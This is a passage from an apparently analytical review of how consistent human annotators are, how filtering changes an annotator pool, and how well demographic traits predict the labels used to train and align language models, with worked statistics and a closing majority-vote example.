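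They applied this scale to two datasets. In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific each rated the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Li and colleagues told participants to rely on their own values and judgement, which makes the dataset descriptive. It also has unusually many annotators per item.

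Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar requests and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical requests but only 65 also had identical replies, and a different reply can deserve a different score.

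In 44 cases, the same person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Every non-attitude involved small talk or a factual question, and only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The cases are therefore good evidence that people give arbitrary scores to greetings, but weak evidence that they do so for moral questions.

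PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they instead compared three pairs of requests they judged equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, annotators scored the reworded version 15 points lower on average. It mentioned maximising power output, which some people may have seen as a less reckless aim.

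*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on moral judgement. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing the patients by eight features, including dependent children, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers differed from the person's usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. People changed their answers more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs.

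Someone choosing at random would depart from their own most common answer about 35% of the time over six to ten repeats. Even the hardest comparisons therefore drew fairly stable answers, though any single answer may differ from the person's usual one. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and use fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and can't tell from choices alone which of these happened.

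Averaging over more people cancels out the effects of tiredness and inattention only if they push answers in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' answers in the same direction. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while answering different questions. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found signs of this in hate-speech ratings, where older and younger people showed different patterns of response to the same set of questions. A gap between age groups could then come from how they use the scale as well as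 from what they think of the post.

### Where the 18.6% comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency differently here. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

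$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in a random set of the same size}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But Li and colleagues chose the requests within each theme to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme has five requests of increasing severity. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another rates them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, a variance of 14. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, the first annotator gets a ratio of 0.89 and the second a ratio of 0.02. The first annotator's ratings look almost random, even though they put the requests in exactly the right order.

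This probably explains part of why annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings ($r = -0.65$). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. But some of the more permissive annotators may have drawn finer distinctions, while stricter ones rated nearly everything in a dangerous-sounding theme close to 100.

To see how filtering would affect the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) changed label when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two numbers (28 out of 150), although the 11 changes came from removing the consistent annotators. Using a random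 half of the annotators would also change some borderline labels, so the share due to inconsistency is probably lower than 11.3%.

They also report that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. This is still a substantial change, and the general warning holds even though the headline numbers are too high. A choice that looks like routine quality control can change which requests count as harmful.

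### Whether filtering changes the pool

If some groups were less consistent than others, filtering would also change the pool's demographics. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for such differences among 97 of the PluriHarms annotators. Race, age, education, income and politics did not significantly predict the inconsistency ratio. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's (standard error 0.024), but this difference was not significant at the 5% level either. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups.

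The study is too small to be that reassuring. After accounting for the measured traits, annotators' ratios had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so a gap of 0.044 is about half a standard deviation. If that estimate were exact, about 60% of women and 40% of men would fall in the less consistent half, and dropping that half would leave an evenly split pool 60% male. The true gap could also be zero. Anyone who filters annotators this way should compare the pool's make-up before and after.

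Filtering annotators can change the views represented in a pool even if its demographics stay the same. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of the annotators would leave a group that is stricter on average, and a table of ages and races would not show the change.

More common filters, which score annotators by their agreement with other people, have a similar problem. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these filters on two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified careless or dishonest annotators. One of the filters was MACE, which Lourie and colleagues used to vet workers for Scruples. The filters often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the average labels moved away from those of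 the honest annotators.

MACE assumes that careless annotators pick answers at random, in proportions that vary from person to person, and that honest annotators give the correct answer. But moral questions may have no single correct answer. Fleisig and colleagues found that most careless annotators gave answers much like everyone else's, and that the recognisable ones tended to repeat a single answer instead of clicking at random. When most people answer "no", someone who always clicks "no" will agree with them often enough to pass as careful.

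*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether annotators label repeated items consistently, since this is reasonable to expect even where people disagree with one another. The check is fairer to annotators with unusual views, provided the repeated items really are the same. But a worker who always clicks "no" would pass it perfectly, so researchers also need some questions with obvious answers.

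### Three roles for annotators

Whether a pool of annotators should represent the public also depends on why anyone should follow its answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have when developers train language models on their judgements.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne thinks complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced here, because nobody is asking the annotators for their own views. This seems right, but it means critics should ask about the designers' values instead.

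Annotators can also supply evidence. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the simplest approach is to sample the community in proportion. A skewed pool of annotators gives a wrong answer, just as a skewed poll does. If the question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, expertise matters more than proportions. Diversity can still help, since people exposed to a particular harm may notice it when others don't. A group that makes up 2% of the population might therefore deserve far more than 2% of the annotator places.

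In the third role, annotators have authority, much like a small legislature. Developers follow the annotators' decision because of who made it, even if they think it is mistaken. The annotators must be representative, because nobody elected them and their only claim to decide is that they were drawn fairly from the public. Coyne adds that the developers must also have agreed to be bound by the result.

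The same pool can therefore be acceptable in one role and inadequate in another. Forbes and colleagues say that Social Chemistry covers the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, so its workers are a source of evidence about that community, though a pool that is 89% white is a poor sample of it. The objection to the pool would be much stronger if someone claimed that its 137 workers had authority to settle moral questions, because they were not a random sample and nobody had agreed to be bound by their judgments.

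Coyne warns against mixing the roles carelessly. Dropping annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense for extension, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of community standards. Developers could also present their own choices as the public's, and so appear less responsible for them than they are.

Coyne would choose the annotators' role separately for each question. A chatbot's tone can be left to its designers, offensiveness calls for evidence about the community, and a political controversy is best left to a representative body. The right role for moral verdicts is less obvious because it depends on what morality is, which demographic data can't show. If there are moral facts, annotators' labels are evidence of them, and good judgement matters more than proportional representation. If moral standards are a community's standards, the annotators should resemble the community.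 If neither is true and reasonable people disagree, Coyne's account leaves the decision to either the designers or the public.

### Annotators' outlook when they apply a rule

The main reply to this view is that annotators' own judgement and biases can still affect their labels when they follow instructions. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators have to use their own judgement in the gaps, and unconscious biases can affect how they apply even a clear rule. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and cite a 2019 study, also led by Sap, in which specially worded prompts reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it. They therefore recommend a diverse pool of annotators for prescriptive annotation as well.

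Their own experiment gives this reply mixed support. Workers who had detailed guidelines disagreed little, so differences in personal outlook could explain little about their labels. But agreement can't reveal a bias that all the annotators share, such as misunderstanding a dialect that none of them speaks. The results from workers who had only a short definition support the reply more strongly, because those workers behaved much like people who had been asked for their own opinion. Many datasets have instructions closer to that short definition than to the detailed guidelines.

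Transcribing a judgement in Social Chemistry requires some interpretation, such as deciding whether "tacky" means "bad" or "very bad", but the regression showed that demographics had little effect on that choice. Workers' own values are more likely to affect their agreement estimates. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the false consensus effect in 1977. If the workers did this too, a group's high estimates could partly reflect its own approval of the judgements. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same workers both what they think and what they expect others to think.

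Researchers who use written guidelines could run a similar check. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they relied on for each item, so nobody can tell whether a label came from the guideline or from the annotator's own view. It identifies one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required annotators to name the guideline they applied. With such records, researchers could see whether groups cite different guidelines for the same post, or cite the same guideline and still choose different labels.

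## How much a person's group says about that person's labels

If the make-up of an annotator pool matters, a person's group should predict that person's labels at least slightly. The prediction can still be poor, as it should be if group averages describe individuals badly, so the dispute is mostly about how well groups predict labels. Researchers have measured this by calculating the share of variation in labels that people's traits account for, and by training models to predict a particular person's answers.

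### Explained variance

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, ran the same kind of regression on ten labelling tasks from eight datasets. The largest dataset is by Deepak Kumar and others (2021), who had 17,280 people in the US rate the toxicity of over 100,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The regression describes the label that person $j$ gives text $i$ as

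$$y_{ij} = \beta \cdot x_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_j$ lists the person's traits, $u_i$ is a random intercept for the text, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including personal taste, mood and slips. The traits' share of the total variance is the marginal $R^2$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\beta \cdot x)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta \cdot x) + \operatorname{Var}(u) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

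Hu and Collier give the range as 1.4% to 10.6%, although their results also include a figure of 0.5%. These percentages somewhat understate how much traits explain disagreement about the same text, because the denominator includes $\operatorname{Var}(u)$, which reflects differences between texts. For example, almost everyone rates a violent threat as more toxic than a recipe, whatever their background. The last column of the table uses Hu and Collier's figures to calculate the percentages without $\operatorname{Var}(u)$.

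| Task | Information about people | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and others) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| Acceptability of actions (Social Chemistry) | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity (*Annotators with Attitudes*) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10% |
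| Sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Toxicity, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 1.7% | 3% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 3% |
| Acceptability of actions, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – |

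Even on the more generous measure, the recorded traits explain at most 15% of the disagreement about a text in this regression. The regression adds up the effect of each trait separately, so it would miss an effect that appears only in, say, older conservatives. Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for that reason. No method could explain all of the remaining variance, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

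The figure for Social Chemistry matters most for Delphi, and it is surprisingly high. In Forbes and colleagues' own regression, education was the only trait that predicted the social judgement, and its coefficient was tiny. One possible explanation is the size of the pool. If a regression has $p$ coefficients to fit and only $J$ annotators, even traits assigned at random will seem to explain a share of about

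$$a \times \frac{p}{J-1},$$

where $a$ is the share of variance that lies between annotators. Suppose that a sixth of the variance lies between the 137 workers, because some people mark everything more harshly than others, and that the regression has 30 coefficients. Random traits would then explain about 3.7% of the variance. A detailed enough description of a worker in a small pool comes close to naming that worker. Kumar and others' pool is much too large for this to matter, but the figure for their dataset includes attitudes and behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of what demographics alone can explain.

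### Why the election survey looks so different

The 71.9% comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Hu and Collier used 2,728 people's answers about their presidential vote. They suggest that traits predict votes so well because American politics has become more polarised, while judging a hateful tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

Both the survey regression and the regression for Kumar and others' data included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, but political attitudes are much more closely related to a vote than general views about online toxicity are to a rating of one particular comment. Survey professionals also tested the wording of their questions to remove ambiguity, whereas annotators often have to guess what an isolated Reddit comment means. The 71.9% therefore shows that personal information can predict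 an answer when it is closely related to the question, but not that race, age and gender predict votes seven times better than they predict labels.

### Why repeated answers are not independent

Suppose two women and two men each rate 50 comments on a five-point scale. One woman is strict and averages 4, while the other three people average 3. The women's average is then 3.5 and the men's is 3. If each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a regression that treats the ratings as 100 independent answers from women and 100 from men gives the gap a standard error of about 0.15. The 0.5 gap would then look like strong evidence that women are stricter.

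But all the evidence comes from one strict person. If we compare two women with two men, using each person's average as a single observation, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the gap itself. If the same four people rated 5,000 comments each, the first standard error would shrink nearly to zero, but we would learn no more about other women.

A random intercept for each annotator fixes the problem. If each person gives $k$ answers and a share $\rho$ of the remaining variance lies between people, ignoring this makes the standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of about

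$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the original POPQUORN regression on offensiveness with and without this intercept. These are four of the effects that had been significant:

| Comparison | Gap without the intercept | Gap with it | Standard error without | Standard error with | p-value with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian participants | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
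| Hispanic and Asian participants | −0.41 | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Ages 60–64 and over 65 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The gaps barely change, but the standard errors grow by a factor of about 3.6, and no demographic effect remains significant. Since each of the 262 participants rated 50 comments, a factor of 3.6 implies a $\rho$ of about 0.24. The 13,036 ratings therefore contain about as much information on group differences as one rating each from 1,000 people.

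The groups may still rate comments differently. A study with a standard error of 0.16 is more likely than not to miss a true gap smaller than about 0.3 points, and nearly all the estimated gaps in this regression are below that size. Pei and Jurgens were wrong only about how certain their estimates were, and the published estimates are still the best ones.

A $\rho$ of 0.24 also means that about a quarter of the disagreement about a given comment comes from some people generally rating higher than others. Demographics explain about 4% of the disagreement in the same data, so they account for at most a sixth of these stable differences between people. The true share is probably smaller, because with a pool of only 262 people, some of that 4% could be chance.

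### Which effects survive

Maurer and colleagues then ran a larger analysis of over 205,000 annotations in four datasets: POPQUORN, D3CODE, parts of Kumar and others' data, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of social media comments. Their model included random intercepts for annotators and texts, text features such as the number of slurs, and interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, as when slurs raise older people's ratings more than younger people's.

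With hundreds of possible effects in each model, some would look important by chance. The researchers therefore used a statistical prior that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Annotator traits that survive on their own | Examples of surviving interactions |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | None | Age with hateful words; gender with names of people |
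| Measuring Hate Speech | None | Age with political ideology; education with words expressing uncertainty |
| D3CODE, in two halves | The moral foundation of care, in both halves | Gender with slurs about prostitution |
| Kumar and others, in three parts | Being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed | Having been a target of toxic comments with views on technology |

Care is the most interesting of the predictors that held up, because it measures what people value. The researchers had divided D3CODE's annotators at random into halves that rated the same texts, so the effect appeared in two separate sets of people. By contrast, the predictors that held up in Kumar and others' data almost restate the label. Someone who wants a comment removed will tend to rate it as toxic, so we learn little about the person when one answer predicts the other.

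In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, age and ideology mattered only in combination. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these patterns together and show little difference between age groups.

Two findings give reason to treat individual interactions with caution. Only about half the effects that survived in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the annotators, even though the halves had similar traits and rated the same texts. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, one interaction, between an annotator being Hindu and a comment having non-standard spelling, seems to have arisen by chance from which annotators received which comments.

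The models also included a separate baseline for each annotator but not a separate sensitivity to slurs, because that would have taken too much computing power. A few older people who react very strongly to slurs could still look like evidence about older people in general, as one strict woman did in the example above. So the analysis may understate the evidence for effects of single traits, because of the prior, and overstate the evidence for interactions.

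### Groups and polarised items

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They find that gender and race consistently explain polarisation, where annotators split into camps rather than spread around one typical answer.

The polarisation score is based on the size of any second peak in the ratings. Suppose 12 people rate a comment, and the numbers choosing 1 to 5 are 6, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The main peak is 6, at a rating of 1. The second peak is 4, at a rating of 5, and it is 3 higher than the count at a rating of 4, the next rating towards the main peak. Dividing this difference of 3 by the main peak of 6 gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means there is only one peak.

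If annotators split by gender, women and men should each be less divided than the annotators as a whole. The researchers therefore compared polarisation within a group with the average polarisation in random groups of the same size, leaving out comments that showed no polarisation. They applied this method to Kumar and others' data, the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, and two DICES datasets, in which people rated the safety of conversations with chatbots. A dash in the table marks a result that was not significant or not reported.

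| Group | DICES, 350 conversations | DICES, 990 conversations | *Annotators with Attitudes* | Kumar and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | – | 0.028 | 0.091 | – |
| Women | – | −0.025 | −0.244 | – |
| African American | −0.043 | 0.091 | – | 0.207 |
| Asian | 0.066 | – | – | – |
| Latino | – | −0.133 | – | – |
| White | – | −0.120 | – | – |

The results vary too much across datasets to be called consistent. The difference between women and men is significant in only two of the four datasets, and race has no significant effect in *Annotators with Attitudes*. For African American annotators, the sign differs between the two DICES datasets. The largest value, 0.53 for transgender annotators in Kumar and others' data, is apparently based on only 31 annotations.

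The signs are also hard to interpret. By the published formula, a negative value means that a group's members are more united than a random group, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret negative values as division within the group. Women in *Annotators with Attitudes* were therefore unusually united if the formula is right, or unusually divided if the explanation is right. Unusual unity would fit a shared view that differed from other people's.

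The significance test also has problems. As the researchers describe it, the test checks whether the average result from random groups differs from the observed value. Generating more random groups makes that average more precise, so with enough of them almost any difference would become significant. The researchers also regroup people separately for each comment. In the smaller DICES dataset, the same 123 people rated every conversation, so one person's habits can affect hundreds of supposedly separate comparisons. A better test would randomly reassign each person to one group for all comments and check how often such reassignments give a result as extreme as the real one. The researchers tried a permutation test of this general kind, but it took too much computing power.

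### How both results can be right

Both studies could still be right, because they test for different effects. Suppose women rate a sexist insult one point higher than men do, and a crude joke about men one point lower. The average gap across the two posts is zero, so gender has no overall effect, even though women and men rate each post differently.

Maurer and colleagues' surviving interactions are effects of this kind, since a trait matters for some wordings but not others. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos likewise warn against merging ratings from different comments, because opposite divisions can cancel out. They also look only at comments on which people split, where group differences are most likely to appear. A trait could affect labels on the most divisive 5% of items and barely change the average label.

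Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that about 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate how far a group explains polarisation. They drew samples of different sizes from the existing ratings and found that the estimates became steadier up to about 20 people and improved little after that. This evidence comes mainly from DICES, because the other datasets have too few annotators per item. It also concerns averages over a whole dataset, so 20 people would not be enough to explain why one comment was divisive.

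Twenty annotators per item may be too few for small groups, because the polarisation measure needs at least three people from a group. If 12% of a pool is Black and each item goes to 20 people at random, only about 44% of items will have three or more Black annotators. Recruiting by group would solve this more cheaply than making every panel larger.

With the usual five annotators, some divisions can't be explained by any grouping. If five people choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every group of three or more of them is still polarised. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many comments like this in the two datasets with about five annotators per comment.

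### Predicting people a model already knows

Prediction is a stricter test than explained variance, because a model is tested on labels that were not in its training data. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 of the annotators in Kumar and others' dataset. Their basic model processes comments with a shared language model and has a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version adds a shared layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third version has the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random.

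The models given real groups did no better than those given shuffled ones. The researchers scored each model with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight. For women's labels, the basic model scored 62.2, the model with real groups 62.3 and the one with shuffled groups 62.4. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. Grouping annotators by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

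This shows that group membership added nothing to what the models had learned about each individual, though it may still be useful when nothing else is known about a person. The average annotator had given about 22 labels, so about 17 were available for training. If $\rho$ is 0.24, as in POPQUORN, the best estimate of a person's usual rating after 17 answers gives the group average a weight of only about 16%, so even a real difference between groups could have improved the predictions only a little.

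### Predicting new people

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings. They combined datasets covering five tasks (intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, conversational safety and sentiment) and 2,614 annotators. The model received either the text alone or the text plus the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an identity number, or both.

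The researchers split the data in two ways. In the first split, the test texts were new but the annotators had also appeared in training. The traits improved predictions on all five tasks, but the identity number improved them much more, and using both gave no further gain over the number alone. In the second split, all the test annotators were new, and the traits made almost no difference.

The traits probably helped because they let the model recognise individual people. If the training data contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those traits identify her as well as an ID number would. To check this, the researchers compared people with unique combinations of traits to people with common ones. The traits helped mainly with people whose combination was unique, and brought no consistent gain for the others.

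The failure on new people is consistent with demographics having a small effect. If demographics explain 4% of the disagreement about a text, even a perfect use of them would reduce the typical error by only about 2% ($1 - \sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.02$). A model trained on a few hundred people would have trouble learning and using such a small effect. Still, these four traits are of almost no help in predicting how a new annotator will rate a comment.

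### Studies in which demographics helped

Other researchers have reported clear gains from demographics, but much depends on what they used as a baseline.

Mitchell Gordon and others (2022) built *Jury Learning*, a system that predicts individual ratings and lets the user choose the make-up of an imaginary jury. With group information, it did better than a baseline that predicted a single combined label for everyone. As Orlikowski and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that group information adds anything to a model of individuals, since part of the gain could come from predicting separate ratings. The full model, which also used annotators' identity numbers, did substantially better than a version that had only group information.

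The most direct counterexample is *When the Majority is Wrong* (Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, 2023), in which adding demographics to a text-only model improved its predictions of individual ratings, while adding identity numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that differences in datasets or model designs may explain it. An identity number helps only if the model has enough labels from that person and a good way to learn from them, so poor results with identity numbers do not necessarily mean that demographics carry more information.

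Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report the largest gains. They argue that earlier attempts failed because they used one trait at a time, and because a separate output layer for each person can't learn much from about 20 labels. Their model combines many traits and learns more similar representations for people who agree about a text. On hate speech, its F1 was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. On toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.486.

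Most of this gain seems to come from a weak baseline. The text-only model learned from majority labels, and its score of 0.415 is for the version with the Sentence-BERT text encoder. With two other standard encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech, and the new model beat it by only about 0.01. On toxicity, the gains were 0.03 to 0.04. With these encoders, simpler ways of adding the traits lowered the hate-speech score.

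The model may also have learned to recognise individual annotators from their traits. The researchers split the data by text, so nearly all the hate-speech annotators in the test set, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test set, had also appeared in training. With six or more traits per person, many combinations will be unique. The researchers did not compare their model with one that used annotator ID numbers, or test it only on annotators who were not in the training data.

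They do include politics and, for one dataset, the importance of religion, which *Beyond Demographics* left out. The remaining gain of a few points on toxicity could therefore reflect real information about people's outlook. Their evidence on which traits matter most is weaker. People with the same education or politics end up close together in the model's representation, but the model builds that representation from those traits, so some clustering was bound to occur.

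### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

In sociodemographic prompting, researchers tell a language model a person's age, race, gender or education and ask it to answer as that person would. If it worked, a developer could simulate a varied annotator pool without recruiting people.

Hu and Collier tried this with six models on four of their tasks. The average gains were small, and most of the improvement in one task came from a version of Llama 2 that had done very badly without the extra information. GPT-4, the best model overall, explained less of the variance in human ratings on three of the four tasks when given information about the annotator. On the fourth, irony, the share it explained rose from 3% to 5%.

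They then used 21 questions from the election survey, which differed in how well people's traits predicted the answers. The best language models did well when the traits were informative, and one captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does for most annotation tasks, the models often captured almost none of it. Language models are much stronger now, but no model can recover information that a list of traits does not contain.

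In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet real demographics from POPQUORN and, as a control, irrelevant details such as a height, a zodiac sign and a house number. Demographic details changed the models' offensiveness ratings by less than 0.2 points on average, on a five-point scale, and the irrelevant details sometimes changed them more.

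The researchers still conclude that demographic prompts have a systematic effect, because the size of the change depended on which demographic trait the prompt mentioned, but not on which irrelevant detail it mentioned. However, they measured only how far the ratings moved, not whether they moved closer to those of real people with those traits, so the prompts may not have made the ratings more accurate.

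Schäfer and colleagues also found that when the prompts contained no demographics, the models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators'. This difference was significant even with a random intercept for each annotator. It does not contradict Maurer and colleagues, because they tested whether groups differ in their average rating, while Schäfer and colleagues measured distance in either direction. That distance can also be larger when a group's ratings are more spread out. As in the other studies, demographics explained little of the variation.

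### Individual differences in moral classification

Nearly all this evidence concerns toxicity, offensiveness and similar labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses labels more closely related to morality. They come from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets with the moral foundations, or their opposites, that the tweets expressed.

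The comparison covered three models, all built on the language model BERT. The first did not use the annotator's identity. The second learned how readily each annotator used each label, using only 69 extra numbers per foundation. The third learned more about how each annotator responded to different kinds of text.

| Foundation | F1 with the annotator ignored | Gain from each person's labelling habits | Further gain from each person's responses to text |
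|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +10.2 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +6.0 |

Giving the model the annotator's identity therefore raised its average score by about ten points. The gain in the middle column mostly reflects how often each person used each label, since the model did about as well when the researchers replaced the learned numbers with those counts. The further gain in the last column means that people also differed in which tweets they thought expressed a foundation.

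The improvement was largest for authority and purity, on which liberals and conservatives also tend to differ. Ren and colleagues could not test whether politics explains this pattern, because they had no demographic or political data on the annotators. Purity may simply be harder to recognise in a tweet. With only 23 annotators, they could have learned little about groups even from complete records.

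As in Social Chemistry, a foundation label records what a text expresses, not what the annotator values. The study shows that individuals differ predictably in how they read moral language, but not whether their groups or their own moral views explain those differences.

### An experiment on moral judgements

None of these studies asked a large, varied sample whether they personally thought an action was wrong, then tried to predict the answers of new people. That experiment is feasible, but it mainly needs many people, since more answers from the same people add little. If $\rho$ is about 0.24, as it was for offensiveness, detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each group if each person judges 50 actions, and about 380 if each judges 500.

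Researchers could recruit 400 Black, 400 white, 400 Hispanic and 400 Asian Americans, making the political mix in each group as even as possible so that political differences were not mistaken for racial ones. They could draw 500 actions from Social Chemistry and Scruples and ask each person to judge 50 of them, chosen at random. Each action would then have about 40 judgements from each group, enough to look for divisions that cancel out in the averages.

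Participants should say what they think of each action and, separately, what they expect most people to think. Asking them about ten of the actions again a week later would show how consistent their answers are, and so how much of the variation could be predicted. The researchers should ask about moral foundations and religion on a different day, so that people don't adjust one set of answers to match the other.

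The analysis should set aside a fifth of the people and predict their judgements from the text alone, then add shuffled demographics, real demographics, attitude measures and each person's first ten answers, in that order. It should also allow each person a separate baseline and separate reactions to different kinds of action. If real demographics predict the judgements of the people set aside better than shuffled ones do, a person's group carries information about that person's moral judgements, and the size of the gain shows how much. If real demographics do no better than shuffled ones but attitude measures improve the predictions, recording annotators' attitudes would be more useful than recording their demographics. If only a person's own earlier answers help, neither demographics nor attitude measures can replace asking that person.

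## Whether a more representative pool would change the labels

Changing the mix of annotators could change a dataset's labels even if traits such as race, age and education are weak predictors of any one annotator's answers. The size of the change would depend on how much the groups' answers differ and how many people vote on each item.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Here is an invented example. Group A makes up 89% of a pool and group B 11%, the same split as between white and non-white workers in Social Chemistry. Asked about a certain act, 60% of A and 30% of B condemn it. The share of the whole pool that condemns it is

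$$0.89 \times 0.60 + 0.11 \times 0.30 = 0.567.$$

If five people drawn at random from the pool vote on the act, the chance that at least three condemn it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.567^k\, 0.433^{5-k} \approx 0.62.$$

In a pool that is 60% A and 40% B, the share falls to 48% and the five-person figure to about 46%.

| Voters | Chance of condemning, 89% A and 11% B | Chance of condemning, 60% A and 40% B |
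|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 46% |
| 101 | 91% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

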